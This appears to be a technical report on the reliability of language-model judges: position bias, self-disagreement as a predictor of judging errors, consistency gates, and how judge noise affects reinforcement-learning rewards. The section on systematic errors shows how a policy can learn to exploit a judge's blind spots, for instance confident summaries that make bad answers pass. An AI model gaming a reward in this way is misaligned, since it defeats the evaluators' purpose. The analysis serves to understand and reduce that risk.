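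The two checks can give very different results for the same judge. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the judges tested, 0.992, but the first position's win rate was 19.2 percentage points away from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a gap of 12.5 points. Those judges ran at temperature zero, which makes repeated verdicts more likely to match. In another study called *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) set the temperature to 1 and still found a wide difference. On a set of software development tasks, Claude 3 Haiku gave its most common verdict in 90% of repeated runs but kept its verdict after an order swap in only 23% of cases.

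Averages over many cases can also hide the effect of answer order. GPT-4.1-mini, one of Yagubyan's two judges, looked nearly balanced, with the first answer winning the majority of runs on 17 of 29 questions. But for both judges, order had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions when each question was analyzed separately.

Swapping the order of the answers exposes only biases towards a position. If a judge favours long or confident-sounding answers, that preference moves with the answer and counts towards *q*. A strong bias of this kind will make the judge pick the same answer in both orders, so it will pass the swap.

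### The rival reading

The cases on which judges contradict themselves are not typical, though this report has so far counted a contradiction as an error like any other. Early studies found position bias, but their figures came from pairs of answers that were close by design. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same question twice and had the judges compare the two similar answers.

The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons, makes the connection between closeness and contradiction precise. It gives every item a strength θ, and the probability that item *i* beats item *j* depends only on the gap between their strengths, Δ = θᵢ − θⱼ:

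P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

| Gap Δ | Stronger item wins | Two independent verdicts disagree | Odds in favour of the stronger item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 20 to 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 4% | 55 to 1 |

A judge that follows this model will often contradict itself on close pairs, even if it knows the strength of every item exactly. Close items also produce circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), if the items are evenly spaced, the expected number of such circles grows only in proportion to the number of items, because nearly all of them involve close neighbours. The number of possible circles grows with the cube of the number of items, so in a ranking of several hundred items, such a judge would produce only a tiny fraction of the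 possible circles.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue from this model that developers have been misreading contradictions. A reversed verdict on a close pair is nearly as probable as the original one, so it provides little information about the judge. On a pair with a gap of 4, the reversed verdict is 55 times less probable than the expected one, so it is strong evidence of a fault. Overall flip rates count both equally, and because contradictions are most common on close pairs, these rates mostly reflect comparisons that have little influence on the final ranking.

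They first tested the argument in a simulation. Every simulated judge agreed with a simulated human on exactly 60% of pairs, and the judges differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The resulting ranking got worse as more of the disagreements fell on pairs whose items were far apart.

### Brocai and Becker's test on real judges

The main experiment used two sets of texts that people had already rated: 200 school reading passages from the CLEAR corpus and 200 essays by tenth-grade students. Teachers had compared the passages in pairs and picked the one students would find easier, while each essay had a score from 1 to 6. Six fairly small judges compared the texts in pairs, in both orders. Brocai and Becker then sorted the pairs by the gap between the two texts' human ratings and compared the closest quarter with the farthest. They also built a ranking from each judge's verdicts and correlated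 it with the human ranking.

| Judge, reading passages | Contradictions, all pairs | Closest quarter | Farthest quarter | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 22% | 28% | 10% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | 34% | 4% | 0.825 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 21% | 30% | 8% | 0.755 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16% | 27% | 3% | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 91% | 54% | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% | 43% | 4% | 0.830 |

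Every judge contradicted itself much more often on close pairs than on far ones, and the essays showed the same pattern. The two GPT judges contradicted themselves at almost the same overall rate on the passages, but GPT-5.4 mini produced a clearly better ranking. It contradicted itself more often than nano on close pairs and less often on far ones.

Gemma 3 4B behaves much like the imaginary judge that always picks the first answer. It reversed itself on 78% of the passage pairs, always picking whichever text came first, yet its ranking was almost as good as GPT-5.4 nano's. When it picked the first text in both orders, the two verdicts cancelled out. Each passage appeared in many comparisons, so the remaining 22% of pairs were enough to put the passages roughly in order.

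The direction of the bias also suggests that judges use position to break ties. When GPT-5.4 mini contradicted itself, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases on the reading passages but 3% on the essays. A fixed preference for one position would not reverse between tasks.

Across the six judges and two collections, Brocai and Becker correlated several measures of consistency with the quality of the ranking:

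| Measure | Rank correlation with ranking accuracy | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency on far pairs | 0.897 | 0.001 |
| Consistency on all pairs | 0.559 | 0.198 |
| Consistency on close pairs | 0.245 | 0.892 |

Only far-pair consistency was a statistically reliable predictor. But the analysis used only 12 data points, two from each judge, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship for the other measures. All the texts come from education, and none of the judges is a frontier model. The essay scores are whole numbers, which left 28% of essay pairs tied, but the correlation for far pairs was the same without the ties. The experiment used only order swaps, so it doesn't show whether contradictions under resampling or rewording follow the same pattern.

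The result also follows partly from how the measure is defined. Brocai and Becker defined "far" by the human ratings, so a judge whose standards differ from the raters' will treat some far pairs as close and contradict itself on them. Far-pair consistency therefore partly measures agreement with people, which ranking accuracy also measures.

### What follows for a gate

If a gate treats all contradictions alike, most of the pairs it acts on will be close ones. For GPT-5.4 mini on the reading passages, nearly nine in ten of the contradictions in the closest and farthest quarters of pairs are in the closest quarter. If the two texts in each close pair really are close in quality, rewarding the wrong one does little harm, because the policy moves towards something almost as good.

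Close calls can still add noise to training under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 6.0, 6.1, 6.0 and 6.1 produce advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1, exactly as scores of 2, 10, 2 and 10 do. A tiny difference that the judge might reverse on the next run can therefore cause as large an update as a big difference would. An update in either direction may be harmless, but random errors cancel less within one group than in a ranking that compares every text many times.

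Contradictions between answers that are far apart in quality deserve more weight, but during training the gate has no human ratings from which to identify those pairs. It could estimate the gaps from the judge's other verdicts. With 16 answers in a group, for example, a developer could fit a Bradley-Terry model to all 120 comparisons and look for contradictions between answers that the model places far apart. But these estimates would reflect the judge's opinion, which could differ from the real gaps in quality. Shi and colleagues found that verdicts more often stayed the same after the answers were swapped when the gap in quality was larger, though with many exceptions. However, they also calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts, and they counted contradictions as ties, so frequent contradictions automatically made a pair look close.

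Two answers can also seem close to a judge when one is correct and the other is wrong. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) asked five models to choose between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, with and without a passage containing the correct answer. The answers were the same in both conditions, but all five models were more sensitive to their order without the passage. With the passage, Gemini 1.5 scored 93.0% when the correct answer came first and 90.9% when it came second. Without it, the scores were 76.5% and 61.2%. The models were answering questions rather than grading, but a judge that lacks the knowledge to check an answer is in a similar position.

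Whether a flagged error does little harm therefore depends on what the reward is meant to measure. Many pairs are nearly equal in readability or general essay quality, so a contradiction about them often does little harm. When the reward measures mathematical correctness, factual accuracy or compliance with a safety rule, one answer may be right and the other wrong, however similar they look to the judge. Brocai and Becker accept that their argument matters less for tasks with objective answers and candidates of clearly different ability. LLMBar fits that exception because one answer in each pair is meant to be objectively better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a correlation of −0.957 across eight judges on LLMBar between accuracy and the rate of contradiction when the order of the answers is swapped. That rate is therefore a good guide to choosing a judge for the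 benchmark, but the correlation doesn't establish that a given judge makes its errors on the cases where it contradicts itself.

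## How well does self-disagreement predict a judge's errors in practice?

When a judge chooses between two answers, self-disagreement after their order is swapped predicts its errors moderately well, but self-disagreement across repeats of the identical prompt seems to predict them poorly. Few studies have compared judges' self-disagreement with their errors case by case, and the largest tests were of models that answer questions rather than judge answers.

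### How AUROC measures a warning

Most of these tests report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties. An AUROC of 1 means that every correct verdict scores higher than every wrong one, and random scores would produce 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong verdicts tend to have higher confidence scores than correct ones.

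Many consistency checks have only two outcomes, because the judge either contradicts itself or doesn't. For such a check:

AUROC = ½ × (share of wrong verdicts flagged + share of correct verdicts passed)

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, 200 of them wrong, and a check flags 110 of the wrong verdicts and 120 of the correct ones. The check flags 55% of the errors and passes 85% of the correct verdicts, so its AUROC is 0.70. A gate that withholds the flagged verdicts keeps 770, of which 11.7% are wrong, compared with 20% of the original 1,000.

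AUROC does not depend on how often the judge is wrong. If 400 of the 1,000 verdicts were wrong and the check flagged the same shares of right and wrong verdicts, its AUROC would still be 0.70, but 26% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

### Tests on judges

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, compared several warning signals on the same judges. They used 2,000 pairs of answers from each of three benchmarks on which people had chosen the better answer, excluding ties. The judges were three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B. Each replied with only a single letter, so the researchers could read the probability of each verdict.

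Bidirectional preference entropy averages the judge's probability for one answer across the two answer orders. The closer the average is to 0.5, the greater the doubt. The score measures overall doubt and doesn't isolate position bias, because a judge that gives answer A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other has the same average as one that gives A 0.65 both times.

| Signal | Calls per pair | AUROC |
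|---|---|---|
| Order swap, averaged probabilities | 2 | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Order swap, votes agree or conflict | 2 | 0.66 to 0.77 |
| Probability of the verdict in one order | 1 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Agreement across prompts with different worked examples | 5 | 0.59 to 0.69 |
| Confidence the judge states as a number | 1 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Agreement across resampled verdicts | 5 | 0.50 or lower in five of six tests |

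The ranges cover every combination of judge and benchmark, except that only the two smaller judges took the five-call tests.

Disagreement across the order swap does help predict errors, but counting votes discards much of the information because a vote doesn't record how close each decision was. In all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, the probability from a single call ranked errors at least as well as the votes from two calls. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports a similar loss on mathematics problems, where models' yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer was right had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.70, while the probabilities behind those verdicts had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87. These AUROCs measure how well the models separated right answers from wrong ones, not how well they predicted their own mistakes.

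Probabilities also predicted errors for judges that return only probabilities. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two such models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* and found that the models' confidence ranked their judgments by likelihood of error on six of seven sets of graded ratings.

The result for resampling is harder to interpret. Badshah and colleagues sampled five verdicts at a temperature of 0.7 and used the share that agreed as the confidence score, which predicted the judge's errors no better than chance in almost every test. But taking the majority of those verdicts raised the smallest judge's accuracy on MT-Bench from 73.8% to 84.3%. That gain is surprisingly large, since Haldar and Hockenmaier gained only about one point from a majority of three. The sampled runs may have differed from the other runs in more than their randomness, which makes the exact AUROCs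 somewhat less certain. Still, agreement between samples is plausibly a weak signal, because repeated runs of one judge share most of their errors.

Rewording the prompt has the least direct support. In the nearest test, *SCOPE* gave the judge five prompts, each with a different set of worked examples, but examples can teach a judge something, so changing them does more than reword the prompt. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) included order swaps and altered rubrics in a risk score for panels of 5 to 17 judges. The score predicted errors in the panel's majority vote with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.79 across five benchmarks. However, it depends mostly on how the judges' preferences compare with one another, so it provides little evidence about rewording prompts for a single judge.

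### A worked gate on financial questions

A larger test shows what a consistency gate accepts and rejects, although its models were answering questions, not judging. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. Three datasets contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams, and the fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables. The researchers changed each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants for each kind of change.

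An answer counted as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With four answers to compare (the original and three variants), a single different answer lowers the score to 0.59, so all four must agree to meet the threshold.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (accepted) | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent (flagged) | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
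| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Self-disagreement does predict errors, since a flagged answer was nearly six times as likely to be wrong as an accepted one. Withholding the flagged answers would keep 90% of the observations and cut the error rate by a third. But it would let through 60% of the errors, and two thirds of the withheld answers would be right. As a pass-or-fail check, self-disagreement has an AUROC of 0.66.

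Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1 only reduced the share of observations that were consistent but wrong from 5.24% to 5.05%, as one would expect if 0.8 already requires near-unanimity. Using a different consistency check would not have helped much either. Averaged over the two models, that share was about 5% when the options were reordered, about 5% when the question came with different reasoning instructions, and about 6% when it was paraphrased.

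The type of question made more difference:

| Dataset | Errors | Errors the gate accepts |
|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 (investment analysis exam) | 515 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 (harder, with multi-step calculations) | 542 | 58% |
| CMT (market analysis exam) | 630 | 60% |
| FinQA (calculations from tables) | 327 | 83% |

On FinQA, the models mostly repeated the same mistake. This is surprising because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, so wrong answers should vary more than they do on a multiple-choice question, and a consistency check should catch more of them. Misreading the table the same way each time would produce this pattern.

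Two features of the test limit how far its numbers generalise. The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, so they are far from independent. Some of the changes also weren't neutral, because negating a question changes its correct answer.

### Fifty answers to the same question

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested resampling alone, again on models answering questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

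Ding measured agreement on each question as the share of samples that gave the most common answer, then calculated the rank correlation across questions between agreement and whether that answer was right. A correlation of 0 would mean agreement did not predict correctness.

| Model | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.52 to 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.38 | 0.58 |
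| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The correlations are all positive, but the largest and most consistent model has the lowest correlation on both benchmarks. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA entries, and its majority answer was wrong on 48% of those, compared with 52% of all GPQA entries. A gate that accepted only high-agreement answers would discard almost a quarter of GPT-4.1's answers and lower its error rate by four points. GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning would benefit more. Its error rate would fall from 42% to 28%, although the gate would accept only 59% of its answers.

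GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is no longer a frontier model. Ding also tested three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, drawing ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, but it was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement questions, and its correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74, versus 0.44 for Opus. With so few questions, the true gap could be much smaller or larger, but these results give no reason to assume that agreement predicts correctness better as models improve.

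Reordering the options revealed instability that was not apparent from resampling alone. On another set of 48 GPQA questions, Ding compared each model's majority answers under the original order and two random ones. The content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across the orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%, even though each model's samples agreed with one another more than 80% of the time on average when the order was fixed.

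Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation, stopping once the answers reached a consensus cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without increasing the error rate. This would save calls for a gate that resamples, but it would not remove errors the judge makes consistently.

### What carries over from answering to judging

Both studies compared answers with an answer key, which makes their error counts more reliable than many in this field. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed research on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% of papers used an automated judge to decide correctness. Only 23% of those papers checked the judge against human judgments.

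The general pattern probably carries over. In both settings, contradictory outputs are wrong more often than consistent ones, but models are consistent so often that many errors go undetected. The financial gate's AUROC of 0.66 is also at the bottom of the range Badshah and colleagues found for order-swap votes.

Resampling is probably less informative for judging than for answering questions. For every model Ding tested, agreement between samples predicted correctness better on AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, than on GPQA, which has four. Wrong samples agree more often when there are fewer possible wrong answers, and a judge choosing between A and B has only one. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, but the near-chance results for resampled judges in *SCOPE* fit this explanation.

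Errors are also less clear-cut when the reference is human preference, because people may reasonably prefer different replies. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates a judge's uncertainty about what experts think from disagreement among the experts, and shows that the usual measure of uncertainty adds the two. An AUROC measured on human preferences therefore partly reflects how well a check finds pairs on which people disagree, and sending those pairs to a person may not settle them.

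### Judges that are consistent but insensitive

Some judges repeat their verdicts so consistently that resampling flags almost nothing. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the scores with the average ratings of nine people.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
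| Correlation with human ratings | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human ratings | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama's scores were nearly 28 points off the human ratings on average, but a gate that withheld every answer with differing scores would have removed less than 3% of them. The human raters agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.967, so noise in their ratings doesn't explain the gap. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards. Judges may track human ratings better on answers from a modern policy. Tiwari also compared averages and did not test whether the few unstable scores were less accurate than the stable ones.

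A judge can also be consistent because it doesn't notice what it is supposed to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested this with scientific claims and the evidence for them. The researchers made harmless edits, such as changes to formatting or word order, and edits that made a claim go beyond its evidence. For example, a claim that a method "may" improve predictions in one river basin might become a claim that it improves them in all basins. Three people independently labelled whether each edit made the claim stronger, and the researchers kept only the edits whose majority label matched the intended effect.

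Seven judges then graded the claims. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of edits that altered the substance. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict on 56.1% of the substantive edits, while Llama 4 Scout did so on 9.3%. The judges detected 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as replacing "some" with "all", but only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may".

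A judge may have detected some of these changes without moving its grade far enough to alter the verdict, so 31.9% could understate its sensitivity. But a gate and a training algorithm receive only the grade. If a judge gives a cautious claim and an exaggerated one the same grade, it can keep giving that grade no matter how often a developer resamples it or rewords its instructions. Consistency checks test only whether verdicts stay the same when they should, so detecting this failure requires edits whose effect people have confirmed.

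### Where the warning is useful

Swapping the order of the answers is the best-supported check for a judge that compares two answers, particularly when the developer can average probabilities instead of counting votes. If the developer can make only one call, the probability the judge assigns to its verdict is nearly as good. Neither result shows what works best for a judge that writes a long explanation first, because Badshah and colleagues removed explanations from their prompts. A judge that scores one answer at a time has no order to swap, and the evidence for the remaining checks is weaker.

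A sensitive check can also flag too many verdicts. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tests judges of image edits. Swapping the order reversed 60.9% of one Qwen judge's verdicts, while repeating the identical request reversed 10.5%. A gate that withheld every verdict reversed by the swap would keep fewer than 40% of the judge's verdicts.

How much a gate must discard depends heavily on the judge and the task. Badshah and colleagues calculated how many of each judge's verdicts a gate could accept if at most 10% of those accepted were wrong. They averaged the judge's probabilities from both orders and set the threshold using pairs with human labels.

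| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (mixed tasks) | 59% | 89% | 94% |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 43% | 47% | 58% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 25% | 50% | 54% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 14% | 20% | not tested |
| JudgeBench (knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code) | 2% | 11% | not tested |

Differences in the judges' accuracy explain part of this pattern. Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on only about 13% of the RewardBench pairs before any gate, so removing a few doubtful verdicts was enough. The two Qwen judges made the most errors on JudgeBench, where they were right only about 60% of the time. Self-disagreement also predicted their errors least well on that benchmark, with AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.60 for both order-swap votes and averaged probabilities.

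Larger and newer judges do much better on JudgeBench. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges on this benchmark and, for 16 of them, measured how often swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. The median rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2%.

These rates also give a rough estimate of how well an order swap would work as a gate. JudgeBench pairs have one correct answer, so subtracting half the rate of changed verdicts from the overall error rate leaves the errors the judge makes in both orders. For GPT-4o-mini, that leaves 32.4 − 19.0 = 13.4 points of error among the 62% of cases it judges consistently, an error rate of about 22% in those cases.

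| Judge on JudgeBench | Verdicts changed by swap | Overall error rate | Estimated error rate when both orders agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.0% | 32.4% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3% | 33.6% | 28% |
| GLM-5 | 22.7% | 19.6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 2% | 4.4% | 3% |

The estimates assume that the judges never call a tie and have the same average accuracy in the accuracy and order tests. The first three judges are not typical, because their rates rose most between the benchmarks. Even so, the table shows that judges with similar overall accuracy can differ in how much a gate helps. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B are both wrong about a third of the time, but Llama repeats more of its errors when the order is swapped. A gate helps GLM-5 most in relative terms, nearly halving its error rate. Claude Opus 4.6 makes few errors and repeats most of them in both orders, so a gate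 could lower its error rate by only about one percentage point.

Repeatability did not predict which judges were accurate. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability but also strong position bias, and it agreed with the JudgeBench answer key least often, at 64.5%. Some other judges had almost no position bias. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged MT-Bench, the answer shown first had a win rate only 0.2 percentage points from 50%.

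A threshold that works on one task may fail on another. When Badshah and colleagues set a threshold for 10% errors on RewardBench and applied it to MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, 15% to 20% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. A threshold set on MT-Bench was too strict for RewardBench, where only 4% to 5% of accepted verdicts were wrong but the gate discarded many more correct ones than necessary. The policy's answers change during training, so a threshold that fits the first batch may not fit later ones. Rechecking it need not take many labels, since in *SCOPE* a threshold set with 200 labelled pairs kept nearly as many verdicts as one set with 1,000.

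## What happens when disputed reward is withheld or given less weight?

Gating has improved trained policies in a few experiments, but the gains are small. The largest credible gain came from gating on disagreement between two judges. In the best-controlled test of gating on a single judge's contradictions, the gain was about one point. Gating mostly removes the random error that slows learning, but leaves the systematic error that changes what the policy learns.

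### Random error mostly slows learning

Suppose a policy writes a good answer with probability *a* and a bad one otherwise. The judge gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and it passes a share *t* of good answers and *f* of bad ones. A simple policy gradient adjusts a number *z* that sets *a* through the formula *a* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Each good answer pushes *z* up by its reward times (1 − *a*), and each bad answer pushes it down by its reward times *a*. The average push is therefore:

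*a* × *t* × (1 − *a*) − (1 − *a*) × *f* × *a* = *a*(1 − *a*)(*t* − *f*)

With a perfect judge, *t* − *f* is 1. A judge that passes 80% of good answers (*t*) and 20% of bad ones (*f*) has a *t* − *f* of 0.6, so it moves the policy in the right direction at 60% of the speed a perfect judge would. Subtracting the group's mean reward lowers *t* and *f* equally, so it changes nothing on average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of *t* − *f* on Python programming tasks by randomly flipping some rewards. The policy improved when *t* − *f* was positive and got worse when it was negative.

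GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which makes random error more costly as the policy improves. This table applies Rad and colleagues' formula to the same 80/20 judge:

| Good answers | Advantage gap between good and bad, perfect judge | Same gap, 80/20 judge | Share of the signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.20 | 60% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.37 | 41% |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.48 | 15% |

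When a perfect judge fails few answers, the spread in rewards is small and each failure counts for more. A noisy judge still sometimes fails good answers, so the spread stays wide. Late in training, doubling the number of steps cuts the remaining bad answers to a quarter with the perfect judge, but only to a half with the noisy one.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random error changes how fast the policy learns but not what it eventually learns. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) instead proves that corrupted rewards lead to a strictly worse policy. Whichever is right, slow learning reduces accuracy in practice because developers stop training after a limited number of steps. Correcting the updates for a reward model's estimated error rates raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. Small amounts of random error may matter little, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*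 (2026) cites experiments in which flipping up to 15% of rewards did little damage.

### Systematic error changes what the policy learns

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a judge's error random if, once we know whether an answer is good, nothing else about the question or answer affects how likely the error is. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. The policy can learn to produce that property, but it can't learn to trigger a random error.

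For example, suppose a judge is easily impressed by a confident summary at the end of an answer:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judge passes | Pass rate compared with the average (47%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 80% | +33 points |
| Bad | 45% | 5% | −42 points |
| Bad, with a confident summary | 5% | 95% | +48 points |

This judge passes only 14% of bad answers overall, so its *t* − *f* is 0.66, better than the 80/20 judge's. But the reward pushes most strongly towards bad answers with confident summaries. As these answers become more common, *f* rises towards 95% and *t* − *f* turns negative.

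Running the judge twice and withholding verdicts when the two runs disagree hardly helps. This gate withholds 32% of the verdicts on good answers but only 9.5% of those on bad answers with summaries. The average push stays at about 33 points towards good answers and 48 points towards bad answers with summaries.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes arithmetic experiments in which systematic false passes caused anything from a plateau to a complete collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors and not on their overall rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) classifies systematic errors by these effects on training. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two repairs to an automatic checker removed the same number of errors, but the resulting policies differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. The number of errors a gate removes is therefore a poor guide to how much it will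 help.

### Withholding compared with averaging

A gate that calls the judge twice should be compared with simply averaging the two verdicts. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the two methods differ only on split votes. Averaging gives a disputed answer a reward of 0.5, while the gate gives it the mean reward of the undisputed answers in its group. If that mean is 0.5, the rewards are identical. If most of the undisputed answers passed, averaging discourages a disputed answer, while the gate neither encourages nor discourages it.

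If the judge's errors are independent between calls, averaging two verdicts halves the variance of the noise. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, show when that matters. They divide the variance of the true reward gaps within a group by the variance of the judge's error. The higher this ratio, the more often GRPO pushes an answer in the right direction:

P(right direction) = Φ(√ratio / √(1 − 1/*G*))

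Here *G* is the group size and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula is for an answer whose true reward is one standard deviation from the group's mean, and it assumes independent, normally distributed errors. In a group of eight:

| True variance ÷ judge's error variance | Right direction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 4 | 98% |

A second call could therefore raise the figure from 86% to 93%. Many answers lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and the direction of their push is less certain. At a ratio of 1, an answer a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean is pushed in the right direction only about 61% of the time.

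Extra calls to the judge reduce only error that varies between calls. Zheng, Yang and colleagues had judges score travel plans for groups of people with conflicting needs. At temperature zero, Gemini 3 Flash gave an unchanged plan the same score every time. But when the researchers changed only the order in which one plan discussed its travellers, the score moved from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. Rerunning the judge on an unchanged plan would not have revealed this instability. Averaging scores would also not remove any bias in how much importance the judge gives each traveller.

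The researchers then designed a steadier reward that fixed each traveller's importance before scoring. A policy trained on it scored 7.07 for how well its plans served the group, compared with 6.50 for a policy trained on one overall judgment and 6.17 before this training. The new reward also included facts checked by software, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from less noise.

### RaRE: weighting two judges and masking their disputes

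Liu and colleagues combine downweighting and withholding in a method called RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles). Two judges rate each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. For each judge, RaRE computes the average rating *E* from the probabilities of the five ratings, and a confidence *c* = 1/(1 + variance). The combined rating is:

(*c*₁*E*₁ + *c*₂*E*₂) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

For example, a judge split evenly between ratings of 2 and 4 has a confidence of 0.5, so its average rating of 3 counts half as much as a rating with a confidence of 1.

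The second step is a mask, which withholds reward by giving a disputed answer the mean of the undisputed ones. At the usual threshold of 0.30, an answer counts as disputed if its two ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale's range, or 1.2 points. Here is a group of four, with each judge's confidence in brackets:

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Plain average | Weighted average | Advantage, plain | Advantage, weighted | Advantage, weighted and masked |
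|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (1.0) | 3 (0.5) | 3.50 | 3.67 | +0.96 | +1.10 | +1.60 |
| B | 3 (0.5) | 2 (1.0) | 2.50 | 2.33 | −0.58 | −0.75 | −0.53 |
| C | 2 (1.0) | 2 (1.0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | −1.35 | −1.21 | −1.07 |
| D | 5 (1.0) | 2 (1.0) | 3.50 | 3.50 | +0.96 | +0.87 | 0.00 |

Weighting has little effect on D, because both judges are certain but contradict each other. Only the mask stops the policy from learning to write more answers like D. The mask also strengthens the push towards A, because replacing D's reward lowers the group's mean and spread.

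D resembles a real case in which a rubric required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The policy's answer was that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated this answer 4.99 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench:

| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
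|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone (best single judge) | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same, with mask | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted average | 0.330 |
| The same, with mask | 0.364 |

Each pair beat the best single judge only when the mask was used. RaRE's two judges cost $4.46 in a training run, while GPT-4o as a single judge cost $18.42 and produced a policy that scored 0.335.

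RaRE scored 0.412 on GPQA Diamond and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs. In another test that shuffled the answer options, RaRE scored 39.3% and the best single judges scored 38.4%.

### How much of RaRE's gain comes from the mask?

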